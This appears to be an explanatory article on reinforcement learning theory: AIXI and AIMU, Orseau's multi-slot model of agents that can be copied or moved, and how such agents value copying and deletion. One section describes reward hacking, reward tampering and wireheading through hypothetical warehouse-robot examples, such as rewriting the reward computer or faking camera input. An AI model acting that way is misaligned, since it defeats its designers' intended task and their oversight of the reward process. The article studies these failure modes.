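# Reinforcement learning agents whose reward is attached to a slot or body rather than to the acting process

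## What reward is attached to in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical signal called reward. The program tries actions without being shown the right answer, and a learning rule adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

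Textbooks draw reinforcement learning as two boxes, "agent" and "environment", connected by arrows. The drawing causes no problems for a chess program, but the agent box stands for several things: the software, the machine it runs on, and the place where reward arrives. An engineer can copy the software to a second machine, or replace it, while reward keeps arriving at the same place. "The agent maximises its reward" then has more than one meaning, and the best action can depend on which is meant.

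### The loop, the return and the value of a policy

At each time step, the program picks an action and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to theoretical agents of this kind, groups the observation and reward together as a "percept". Reward reaches the program by the same route as everything else it senses. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action.

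A single reward rarely matters by itself, because an action now can open or close off rewards later. So the quantity of interest is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose rewards of 1, 2 and 3 arrive over three steps and γ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23, compared with 6 without discounting. At γ = 0.5 the return is 2.75, and the late 3 counts for less than the early 1. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite: a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Aslanides allows any discount schedule whose weights have a finite sum, while Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, add up the reward over a fixed number of future steps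 without discounting.

Environments can be random, so the same policy can earn different returns. The value of policy π in environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the average return π would earn there, given the history so far. A value function gives this value for every history. When theorists write that an agent maximises reward, they nearly always mean that it maximises value.

Each reward r in the formula is indexed only by time, not by where it is delivered or whose it is. Most of the difficulties below start from that omission.

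The agent does not compute its own reward. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it sits inside the same casing. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as environment, and so does the circuit that works out its reward. If the agent could set its reward directly, the reward would no longer define a task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement as a reward function (typically a computer program on a nearby machine), a mechanism that feeds it sensor data, and sometimes a way for the user to update it. The convention treats this ordinary hardware and software as outside the agent's control, but does not prevent the agent from tampering with it.

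### AIMU and AIXI

To prove anything about what a reward maximiser does, theorists need an agent whose behaviour they can derive from its definition. Two such agents recur. AIMU (usually written AIμ) knows the true probabilities of its environment, μ, and follows the policy with the highest value there:

AIMU: choose π to maximise V(π, μ)

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, does not know its environment. It weighs every computable environment by simplicity and maximises the weighted average:

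AIXI: choose π to maximise Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν's behaviour. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept. If the 20-bit environment predicted ten percepts with certainty and the 10-bit one gave each of them a probability of one half, the two weights would be equal after those ten percepts.

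The mixture learns fast. Veness and colleagues, building on Hutter, show that if the true environment is computable, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, however long the run. If K(μ), the length of the environment's shortest description, is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693 over infinitely many steps, so the expected errors must approach zero.

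Good prediction does not guarantee good performance, though. Aslanides notes that AIXI learns how good its own policy is but may not find the best one, because it can stop exploring too soon, and that a badly chosen prior can make it perform arbitrarily badly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that other agents may beat AIXI in particular environments, but none earns more expected reward on average across all environments when simpler ones are weighted more heavily.

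Neither agent can be built. AIMU needs information that nobody has, and AIXI needs K, which no program can compute in general. AIXI's planning would also take far too much computation, since with two actions and four possible percepts, looking ten steps ahead means considering more than a billion sequences. Veness and colleagues built a workable approximation that samples possible futures and uses a much smaller class of environments, but they treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited.

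That standard is useful because any strange behavior by AIMU must come from its objective. When a real robot behaves strangely, it is often hard to tell whether the cause is its objective or poor learning. However, we cannot infer from a theorem about AIMU how closely any trained system will resemble it.

AIXI also assumes that the agent acts on its environment from outside, which matters more for this subject than how much computation AIXI needs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, under this assumption, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is running his own mind. A robot's controller can be overwritten, because its code sits on a disk that other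 people can reach.

An obvious way to remove the boundary between agent and world is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same universal method it uses for percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept just copies the last action. For some action sequences, the probability the agent assigns to the true percepts goes to zero. An adversary has to pick those actions, and whether the agent would ever pick them itself is an open question. A version with rescaled probabilities does learn to predict deterministic environments.

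### Four things in one box

A hypothetical warehouse has two identical robot bodies, A and B. Each has wheels, an arm, a computer and its own shelf. A separate computer on the wall monitors both shelves through a camera and sends a body one point for each parcel that lands on that body's shelf. One program runs in body A, and body B is empty.

Body A is a slot, meaning a place that holds one agent program and receives observations and rewards. The term comes from the multi-slot model, a formal treatment of agents that someone can copy or delete. The program running in the slot, together with its memory, is the acting process. The learning rule is the code that changes the program in response to reward. It could run outside the robot, in a data centre that collects the day's logs. The reward rule is "one point per parcel" and is stored on the wall computer. The reward rule, the camera and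 the link to the robot make up the reward channel.

The reward that follows a program and the reward that arrives at its body are the same as long as the program stays in that body and nobody interferes. Suppose a technician moves a program from body A to body B after the first step. The program earned 1 point in body A, and it earns 3 points at each of the next two steps in body B, whose shelf is beside the loading dock. With γ at 0.9, the reward that followed the program is 1 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 6.13. The reward that arrived at body A is 1 if the body stays empty, or 2.71 if a different program takes it over and earns 1 point at each of those two steps. All three numbers are correct sums of discounted reward, so an agent deciding whether to allow the move needs to know which of them it is maximising.

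Copying is a harder case. Suppose the original stays in A while a duplicate starts up in B, and at the second step one body receives 1 point and the other receives 3. The standard definition assumes a single stream of reward, so an extra rule is needed to specify whether r₂ is 1, 3, their sum or their average.

The program can also change while the body stays where it is. The technician might install a new version, or the program might edit its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators can in principle modify itself. Ordinary training is a milder case, because each update leaves a slightly different program in the slot. The program that collects a later reward is therefore not quite the one that chose the earlier action. An agent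 that plans ahead has to take some view on whether its successor's reward counts.

The program can also remain in the same body but lose control of it. If a supervisor takes over body A with a joystick for a minute and delivers four parcels, body A receives four points that the program did nothing to earn. Unless the log records the takeover, the learning rule will credit the program with the supervisor's work. The opposite error occurs when a safety controller halts the robot at the top of a staircase. Because the robot doesn't fall, the program never receives the penalty from which it might have learned to stop by itself.

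In the remaining case, the program can control the reward channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave their theoretical agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent directly control its own inputs, including reward. They also studied environments that can read and write the agent's program, combining two of these separations in one model.

### Planning for reward and being shaped by it

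AIMU and AIXI are planners that calculate how much reward each course of action would bring and choose the one with the most. Most trained programs come about differently, but the two kinds are easy to confuse because people describe both as "maximising reward".

A learner has two buttons and presses each with equal probability. Its average reward so far is 0, and it then presses the left button and receives a reward of 1. A standard learning rule raises a number attached to the left button and lowers the number attached to the right one. With a step size of 0.1, this increases the chance of pressing left from 50% to 52.5%. The learner does not forecast reward or represent the wall computer, and it would be odd to say that it wants points.

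If AIMU is told that only body B will receive points from tomorrow, it changes its plans today. By contrast, a program that past rewards have trained to stack parcels on shelf A will keep stacking them there until new rewards change it. The learning rule selects for behaviour that earned reward in training, and many different programs behave alike in training.

One of those programs might itself plan, either for reward or for some other goal that happened to produce good scores. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent. They consider only what the training objective rewards, not what a learned model might be optimising internally. Researchers disagree about whether large trained systems do come to seek reward. A proof about AIMU therefore applies to a trained network only if we also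 assume that training produced something that plans for reward.

### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking is the broad term for obtaining reward that the designers did not intend, by any means. For example, the robot in body A might lift one parcel on and off its shelf all day and collect a point each time. The wall computer is working correctly, but the designers wrote a bad rule and the robot exploits it.

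Reward tampering is improper influence on the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude cases like parcel-juggling from it, and they divide it into two kinds. In one, reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward. For example, the robot breaks into the wall computer and replaces one point per parcel with a million points per second. They also count changing the program's output, or interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates the rule, as reward-function tampering. One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game. A particular sequence of moves runs arbitrary code, so a capable enough player could set the score directly.

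In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward rule unchanged and alters the rule's input. For example, the robot props a photograph of a full shelf in front of the camera. The wall computer still awards one point per parcel, and it correctly counts the parcels in the photograph. Everitt and colleagues identify this with Ring and Orseau's delusion-box problem.

These definitions depend on what counts as "improper" influence. In Everitt and colleagues' account, the user assumes that certain conditions will hold, under which the reward function should come to match the intended one, and the agent tampers with that function when its influence makes one of those conditions fail. Whether an act is tampering therefore depends on more than the physical act. If the user has asked the robot to propose a better scoring rule, a new rule on the wall computer may be what the user wanted. Everitt and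 colleagues also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' moods to gather more "likes", which they count as tampering only on the assumption that the intended task was to serve useful content.

"Wireheading" draws on the oldest idea of these terms and has the least consistent meaning. It refers back to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and neglected to eat and sleep. Authors now use the word for anything from rewriting the reward program to the whole family of reward problems. Everitt and colleagues record both uses in one paper. They first give "wireheading" as a name for problems similar to reward tampering in general, then a few pages later limit it to an attack on the reward program or its output, as distinct from interference with feedback. They cite Bostrom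 and Yampolskiy for both uses.

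## A formal model of agents that can be copied between bodies

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIMU and AIXI to agents that can be copied, like the warehouse program whose two copies receive 1 point and 3 points at the same step. It starts from the question of whether the person who steps out of a teleporter is the same one who stepped in. This is only a thought experiment for people, but an engineer can already stop a software process on one robot, transfer its memory to an identical robot and restart it there.

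### Slots, copies and the order of events

The model numbers its slots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and any of them can be empty. An agent's memory contains its policy and its own history of actions and observations. Reward is part of the observation, so r(o) stands for the reward contained in observation o. A single environment serves all the slots, and each time step has three stages:

1. Every agent chooses an action. The environment receives all the actions, along with the slot each one came from.
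2. The environment copies and deletes agents, all at the same moment.
3. The environment sends an observation to every slot that now holds an agent.

A "copy set" describes what the second stage does to one agent. It lists the slots that receive a copy of that agent. With only two bodies, the program in A can have four copy sets:

| Copy set of A | Result for the program in A |
|---|---|
| {A} | It stays where it is |
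| {B} | It moves to B |
| {A, B} | It continues in A, and a duplicate starts in B |
| { } | It disappears |

Staying put therefore counts as a copy from a slot to itself, and a slot that receives no copy is empty afterwards. No slot can receive copies from two agents at once, so every program has exactly one chain of ancestors, which might have occupied slots 8, 2, 3, 3 and 7, in that order. A program can have several successors, or none if it isn't copied.

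Because copying comes before observation, two copies start with the same memory and can then see different things. If they see the same thing, their memories stay identical and neither can tell which one it is. The model gives agents no direct access to their slot numbers, the copy sets or each other's actions. An agent can work out which body it is in only if its observations reveal it.

An agent may be unable to tell from its observations that copying takes place. Orseau constructs an environment that duplicates every program at every step, showing 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After ten steps it contains 1,024 programs, each of which has seen a different string of ten digits. For any deterministic single-agent environment that shows only 0s and 1s, exactly one of these programs has the history that environment would have produced. No history can therefore rule out the duplicating environment.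 However, the duplicating environment does not affect what an agent should do, because it shows the same observations whatever the agent does.

The model also assumes that agents do not interact. What happens to an agent depends only on its own history, its action and the numbers of the slots involved. Identical programs in A and B may earn different rewards for the same action because B stands beside the loading dock, but the robot in A can never take a parcel that the robot in B was about to pick up.

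That is a severe restriction for a warehouse. Orseau adopts it to avoid the grain of truth problem. AIXI's learning guarantees cover only computable environments, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable.

### Which future counts

AIMU picks the policy with the highest expected future reward, so someone has to specify which future observations belong to the agent. Orseau finds no single obvious answer. The agent could count the observations that arrive in slot 1, or in the slot it occupies now. It could count those of its first copy, of all its copies with some weighting, or of only the copies that do worst. It could also include every agent that shares an ancestor with it, or every agent with the same history, related or not. Orseau also lists two absurd candidates, which are the slot whose number is the t-th prime at step t and all agents that have ever output the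 actions 11011. All of these definitions are mathematically valid, so an agent could plan perfectly for any of them.

In his talk on the model, Orseau suggested a behavioural test in which a rational agent is offered a reward for an action that also has another consequence, such as a move to another body. If the agent refuses, something in that consequence does not preserve its identity, and Orseau concludes that "the rewarded agent is not the same as the acting agent".

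The test works only if the offer is otherwise a good one. A robot might refuse a point for driving off the loading dock because the crash would lose it ten points later, and that refusal would not be evidence about identity. The test also cannot uncover an identity that exists apart from the agent's objective. On Orseau's view, identity depends on what the agent predicts its future will be. For these idealised agents, the designer settles that by choosing a value function, and Orseau worked out three such functions.

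### The copy-centred agent

The copy-centred agent counts the future reward of all its direct copies, equally weighted. In the opening example it would value the next step at ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 points. In general, the value of taking action a after history h is:

V_cpy(h, a) = Σ P(i) · w(i→j) · μ(i→j, o) · [r(o) + γ · V_cpy(hao)], summed over slots i and j and observations o

Here P(i) is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is currently in slot i, and w(i→j) is the weight it gives to a copy in slot j. μ(i→j, o) is the probability that the environment makes this copy and sends it observation o. The bracket contains the reward in that observation plus the discounted value of everything afterwards. hao is the old history h with the new action a and observation o added.

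P(i) is the probability that slot i holds an agent with exactly the history h, divided by the sum of the same probabilities for all slots. If the probability is 0.9 for body A and 0.3 for body B, then the agent is in A with probability 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 can add up to more than 1 because both bodies may hold agents with that history at once. If the environment is deterministic and two agents share the history, each of their slots has probability one half.

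The weight w(i→j) is the probability that slot j receives a copy, divided by the sum of those probabilities for all slots. If copying is deterministic, the weight for each slot that receives a copy is one divided by the number of copies.

Weighting the copies keeps the total discounted reward finite. Suppose the number of copies doubles at every step, each copy earns 1 point per step, and γ is 0.9. If every copy counted in full, the discounted terms would be 2, 3.6, 6.48 and so on, and their sum would be infinite. An agent cannot choose between two actions that both have infinite value. With equal weights that sum to 1 at each step, the total is 10, the same as for a single program that earns 1 point per step.

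This explains why some weighting is needed but not why it should be uniform. Weights of 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the duplicate would also keep the sum finite, and Orseau describes the uniform choice as arbitrary. He suggests equal weights could mean either that the agent "cares" about all its direct copies or that it predicts it will become one of them but does not know which.

The second interpretation fits the formula better. An agent that expects to become one of its copies at random should average over them. If it valued each copy for its own sake, a total would seem at least as natural, and the total is finite whenever copies multiply slowly enough. Averaging makes the agent indifferent to how many copies it has, so a hundred copies earning 1 point each are worth the same as one copy earning 1 point. An extra copy with a poor future also lowers the overall value, even if it takes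 nothing from the others.

Equal weighting at each split does not give equal weighting overall, either. If the environment copies a program into three bodies at once, each copy gets a third. If the program instead splits in two and one of the two splits again a step later, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, even though the same three bodies end up occupied. This assumes that each program's observations show where it is.

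The formula has another problem when the copying is random. If a coin toss decides whether the program moves to A or to B, exactly one copy always survives. But the formula multiplies each destination's probability of ½ by a weight of ½, giving ¼ each and ½ in total, so the agent values certain survival at half of what it is worth. Averaging over the copies within each outcome before multiplying by the outcome's probability would remove the problem. It does not arise when the agent's action fully determines the copying.

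The formula counts no further reward after deletion. If the program has a 50% chance of being deleted and otherwise continues in one slot, that slot keeps its full weight of 1, but the chance of deletion halves the expected reward. Deletion is therefore a loss only when the future rewards would have been positive. A program that expected only penalties would maximize its expected reward by having itself deleted.

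### The static slot-centred agent

A slot-centred agent counts only the future reward received on one particular slot. In the static version the designer fixes that slot, s, in advance:

V_sta(h, a) = Σ μ(s→s, o | always in s) · [r(o) + γ · V_sta(hao)], summed over observations o

Orseau compares the slot to a bank account. The agent tries to maximize the balance of this account and is indifferent to every other account. All its copies try to maximize the balance of the same account, wherever they are.

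The analogy is imperfect because a bank account keeps its deposits no matter who makes them, whereas the formula counts a reward only if the agent has been in slot s the whole time. In the warehouse example, a technician moved the program out of body A and a different program took over there. Of the 2.71 points of reward that arrived at A, the static agent for slot A counts only the 1 point from before the move, and it would count nothing more even if it later returned to A.

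Orseau imposes this condition partly because the agent would otherwise have to predict what other occupants of its slot will do. That would bring back the interaction between agents that the model was built to avoid, and he leaves the problem open. The static agent therefore maximises the reward that arrives at its body during one unbroken stay, rather than all the reward that arrives there.

The condition also produces odd behaviour in duplicates. Suppose a copy of the static agent for slot A starts up in body B. If its observations do not reveal where it is, it plans as though it had always been in A, because the formula allows for no other possibility. If its observations prove that it is in B, the formula gives every action a value of zero. The copy then has no preference, so it takes the first action in the list, following the model's rule for breaking ties.

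### The dynamic slot-centred agent and time consistency

The dynamic slot-centred agent first estimates which slot it occupies, and then counts future reward on that slot alone. If it cannot be sure, it weights the candidate slots by P(i):

V_dyn(h, a) = Σ P(i) · V_dyn,i(h, a), summed over slots i

V_dyn,i(h, a) is the value of action a, counting only the rewards at slot i. Unlike the static agent's target, this agent's target depends on which slot it is in. A program in slot A ignores whatever would happen to it in slot B, but after moving to B it would count only B's rewards.

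Planning becomes more complicated when the agent knows its slot now but its successor will not. Theorists require plans to be time-consistent, meaning that if the agent reaches a future situation, it takes the action it predicted it would take there.

Suppose the program can determine that it is in body A, and γ is 0.9. It can either continue alone and receive nothing at this step, or be copied into A and B, in which case each body immediately receives 0.5 points. Because the two copies receive the same observations, neither can determine which body it occupies. At the next and final step, every program chooses between two jobs. Sorting gives 2 points in A and none in B, while loading gives 1 point in A and 5 in B.

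The program counts only body A, so it prefers that its successor there sort. If it assumes the successor will sort, it values duplication at 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 points and carrying on alone at 1.8, so it accepts duplication. But the successor gives each body a probability of one half. It therefore values sorting at 1 point and loading at 3, so it loads. Duplication brings body A only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points, less than the 1.8 it would have received if the program had refused.

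Orseau's formula correctly predicts the successor's action by computing it under the successor's own uncertainty, then counts the reward that action will bring on the slot the agent occupies now. The agent and its successor still have different objectives, but time consistency only requires the earlier program to predict the later one's choice correctly.

The same requirement affects the copy-centred agent. The formula discards the agent's current slot estimate rather than carrying it forward through the calculation, because the later program will have access only to its history.

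Each of the three agents has a learning counterpart that replaces the known environment μ with a weighted mixture of all computable multi-slot environments, as AIXI does with ordinary environments.

### Later work on copies and embedded agents

Little later work appears to build directly on these definitions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists Orseau's multi-slot papers in its bibliography, but theorists interested in agents that are part of their environment have mostly taken other approaches.

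One of those routes, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), is older and more general than the multi-slot model. In it, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Wyeth and Hutter point out that in the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape. They doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The multi-slot model is much less general, but its value functions are simple enough to calculate with.

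Orseau also stipulates that each copy has a numbered slot with its own channel, which keeps the copies' inputs and outputs separate. This avoids a problem that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise in *Embedded Agency*. They argue that a sufficiently large environment might contain copies of the agent, and that the agent would then no longer have well-defined input and output channels.

Of the model's assumptions, later theory has done most to make the ban on interaction avoidable. Wyeth and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, built with "reflective oracles". A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves, and it sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. With one, an AIXI-like agent can include other agents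 like itself among the environments it considers. A slot-centred agent that had to forecast the next occupant of its slot would need something like this. The construction still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter discuss it for embedded agents in general, without applying it to slots.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of the agent. Each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection, but this agent cooperates because it expects its copy to choose as it does.

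That agent still maximises only its own reward, and it cooperates because mutual cooperation gives it more reward than mutual defection. Orseau asked whose reward an agent should count after a split, whereas Meulemans and colleagues ask how an agent should predict a copy whose reward it does not count. A complete theory of copied agents that meet each other would need to answer both questions. The theory from Meulemans and colleagues also requires all the agents to share the same oracle, which in effect makes their predictions consistent in advance.

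The most similar practical learning system comes from wireless networking, where sending duplicates of a data packet raises the chance that one gets through. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) treats each packet as an agent that can decide how many copies of itself to make and what each should do first. As in Orseau's model, the copies act independently after the split. The objective, however, sums the costs of all the copies but counts only the best copy's success reward.

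The difference matters even in a toy problem. Wolfe and colleagues consider two options with random payoffs: a stable one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 30. The middle column below gives their estimates for two copies when only the better result counts. The last column gives the values the copy-centred agent would assign to the same pairs using equal weights.

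| Options the two copies take | Better result only | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Both stable | 11 | 10 |
| One stable, one noisy | 20 | 7.5 |
| Both noisy | 22 | 5 |

The order reverses completely between an agent that needs only one success, which should gamble with both copies, and an agent that expects to become one of the copies at random, which should play safe with both.

Wolfe and colleagues also trained their agents to cross a simulated gap by any of three bridges: a short narrow one, a long wide one and one in between. Each copy received a penalty for every step and a larger one if it fell. When movement was perfectly reliable, the trained agents sent a single copy. When movement was unreliable and the penalties were low, they generally sent more, but when movement was highly unreliable and the penalties were high, they again sent only one. In another version, one randomly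 chosen bridge was broken in each episode, so every copy on it failed, and the agents learned to spread their copies over at least two bridges.

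## What these agents choose when offered a move or a copy

The copy-centred and slot-centred agents count different future rewards, so a suitable offer should make them choose differently. Orseau proved eight propositions about two such offers in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), the companion to his multi-slot paper. In one, the environment cuts the program out of its slot and pastes it into another, so only one program exists at any time. In the other, the environment copies the program to a new slot and deletes the original one step later, much as a computer does when it moves a file to another disk.

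Orseau takes the question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. *The unimportance of identity* reports that some people regard this as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller would be making a terrible mistake, because whoever wakes on Mars would be only a replica. Parfit (1987) also describes a scanner that leaves the original traveller alive, so that he meets his replica and then learns that he is about to die. Orseau's copy-then-delete offer follows the same order.

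### Locationists and contentists

Orseau names two extreme views of what an agent is. Locationists identify an agent with its location, meaning the hardware it runs on, while contentists identify it with its information, meaning its software and memory. If a technician moves the warehouse program from body A to body B, a locationist would say the agent in A has ceased to exist, and a contentist would say it is now in B. If the technician leaves the original running and starts a duplicate in B, the locationist still has one agent to care about, the one in A, but the contentist has two equally good candidates.

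Orseau calls his slot-centred agents locationists and his copy-centred agent a contentist, but neither label fits perfectly. A slot-centred agent stops counting the reward at its slot once a different program takes over there, whereas a strict locationist would have no reason to stop. The copy-centred agent is a contentist in that all its copies start with the same memory. But it keeps counting them after their memories diverge, and it doesn't count an unrelated program that ends up with the same memory as one of them.

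Ordinary people seem willing to accept that one person can be in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri told 50 people a story in which Derek steps into a teleporter on Earth. One figure then steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of the 50, 70% said that Derek had hugged both women, and 56% said he was on both planets. These answers are closer to the contentist view. However, the readers were describing a story and did not have to decide whether to step into the machine, as Orseau's agents do.

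### Moving by cut and paste

At every step the agent has two actions. Staying in its slot yields a reward of R′, and moving to the next slot yields a reward of R, where R is positive and R′ is zero or more. The agent observes only its reward, and it has the same two options at the next step wherever it ends up.

The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is larger than R′. It has exactly one successor whether it moves or stays, so that successor gets full weight. The same offer repeats at every step, so everything after the current step is worth the same in both cases. If staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 1.01, the agent moves at every step.

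If R′ is positive, both slot-centred agents refuse to move, however large the reward for moving. Moving is worth zero to them because it takes the program off the only slot whose rewards count, while staying is worth at least R′. They would therefore choose a hundredth of a point in their own slot over a million points in the next.

If staying brought only penalties, a slot-centred agent would leave, just as a copy-centred agent in that position would have itself deleted. It would leave even if it then lost 100 points at every step in the new slot. Orseau's propositions do not cover this case because he excludes negative rewards, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a similar result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They showed that AIMU avoids an action that leads to certain death when rewards are never negative, and seeks such an action when all rewards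 are negative. In their formalism, a dead agent receives no more percepts, which adds zero to the sum of its rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward normally does not change what an agent chooses, but it can when the agent's choices can end the stream of reward that it counts.

AIXI's formula does not include slots, but Orseau can still place AIXI in this environment because AIXI records its history in the same way as the other agents. AIXI treats the offer as an ordinary choice between two buttons, one giving reward R and the other R′. Orseau proved that for any margin ε > 0, there is a history after which AIXI takes the larger reward whenever the two differ by more than ε.

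The proof divides AIXI's candidate environments into those that will match this two-button world forever and those that could be distinguished from it by some future experience. In the worst case, the wrong button is better by the largest possible amount in every distinguishable environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, these environments can outweigh a difference in reward of at most 1/(1 − γ) times the ratio of their weight to the weight of the matching ones. If that ratio is 0.004 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.04, so AIXI takes an offer that is better by 0.05. Suitable further experience rules out more of the distinguishable environments, and the limit shrinks towards zero.

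The proposition does not say that AIXI will gather this experience by itself. Somebody may have to make it press both buttons.

### Copying first and deleting later

The copy-then-delete offer also gives the agent R′ for staying. If the agent accepts, the environment places one copy in the next slot, where it receives R, and leaves another in the old slot, where it receives 0. One step later the environment deletes the copy in the old slot, whatever that copy does. The surviving copy then gets the same offer.

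Because the offer never changes, the copy-centred agent's best policy is either to refuse every time or to accept every time. Refusing forever is worth

V(never copy) = R′ + γR′ + γ²R′ + … = R′/(1 − γ)

To find the value V of always accepting, give each copy a weight of ½. The survivor receives R and then faces the same choice again, so it contributes ½(R + γV). The doomed copy receives 0 and has no future, so it contributes nothing. Therefore

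V = ½(R + γV), which gives V(always copy) = R/(2 − γ)

The agent accepts if R/(2 − γ) is larger than R′/(1 − γ), or in other words if

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R′ at 1, never copying is worth 10 points. If the reward for each copy is 10 points, always copying is worth 10/1.1 = 9.09, so the agent doesn't copy, even though the reward is ten times what it gets for staying. If the reward is 12, always copying is worth 10.9 and the agent copies. The reward must exceed 11R′ for the agent to copy, or 101R′ at γ = 0.99. In the cut-and-paste case any reward above R′ was enough, although both procedures leave one surviving program, which is in the new slot and has received R.

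A copy that exists for only one step can make a large difference. An agent that accepts a copy only once, with γ = 0.9 and R′ = 1, loses the 1 point it would have received for staying. It also loses half the value of all later rewards, because half of its weight goes to a copy that receives none of them. Those later rewards are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so the total loss is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 points. The reward for copying also counts at half its value, so it must exceed 11 points to make up for the loss.

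When the environment deletes the doomed copy, that copy's half of the weight does not pass to the survivor, so after ten copies the survivor's rewards count for 1/1,024 of their full value. Always copying is therefore never worth more than R, even to an extremely patient agent, whereas the value of staying grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At these discount factors, the doomed copy's missing future lowers the value of copying more than its zero reward does. If it also received R during its single step, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would fall from 11R′ to 5.5R′, which is still far above R′.

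The printed proof of this result contains two slips. Orseau attaches the weights of one half to action 0 (staying), although he defines the environment so that action 1 produces the two copies. He also gives R to the copy in the old slot and 0 to the copy in the new one, which reverses the definition. The thresholds are still correct, because the two weights are equal and the copy-centred value does not depend on slot numbers.

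The thresholds depend on how the agent weights its copies. If it shared its weight equally among all the copies that exist at each step, the survivor would recover the doomed copy's share after each deletion, and the threshold would be 2R′ whatever the discount factor. Wolfe and colleagues used a rule for their network packets that counts only the best copy's success. Under that rule, the doomed copy in this example would not count against copying, so the threshold would be R′. An agent with γ at 0.9, offered 10 points for copying or 1 for staying, would refuse the copy under Orseau's weighting and accept it under either alternative.

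We can use the propositions to work out what follows from a chosen value function, but not to determine which value function a built system has, or whether it has one.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tried to derive such weights instead of choosing them. He assumes that a random computer program generates the sequence of a person's mental states. The weight that one state gives to another then depends roughly on the length of the shortest program that turns the first into the second. To judge teleportation, he would compute the weight that a traveller's mental state the day before the trip gives to the state the day after, and compare it with the weight between two states equally far apart in the life of someone who stayed at home. If the ratio is close to one, teleportation can be an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close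 to zero, it amounts to suicide. He gives no numerical answer because nobody can approximate these quantities efficiently. The weights also still depend on a choice, since a reader who rejects the assumption about random programs has no reason to adopt them.

Both slot-centred agents refuse the copy-then-delete offer whenever R′ is positive, because their own slot would receive 0 reward and then be left empty. This complicates Orseau's proposal to detect identity by what an agent refuses, since the copy-centred and slot-centred agents both refuse at 10 points against 1. An observer would have to raise the offer to 12 points to tell them apart.

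### Why AIXI never expects to be the deleted copy

After suitable experience, AIXI accepts both the copy-then-delete offer and the cut-and-paste offer for a reward only slightly above R′. The table shows the choices at γ = 0.9, assuming R′ is positive and AIXI's margin ε is negligible.

| Agent | Moves for 2R′ | Copies for 2R′ | Copies for 12R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Yes | No | Yes |
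| Slot-centred | No | No | No |
| AIXI, after suitable experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIXI differs from the copy-centred agent because of the evidence it has. Any program that gets the offer again has survived every earlier copying. Its history contains an R for each acceptance, just as it would if the environment had been moving it by cut and paste. The copy left in the old slot observes a 0 where AIXI had predicted R, but the environment deletes that copy after its next action, so its observation never enters the history of a program that still has the choice. Orseau calls this selection of survivors "a kind of 'anthropic effect'".

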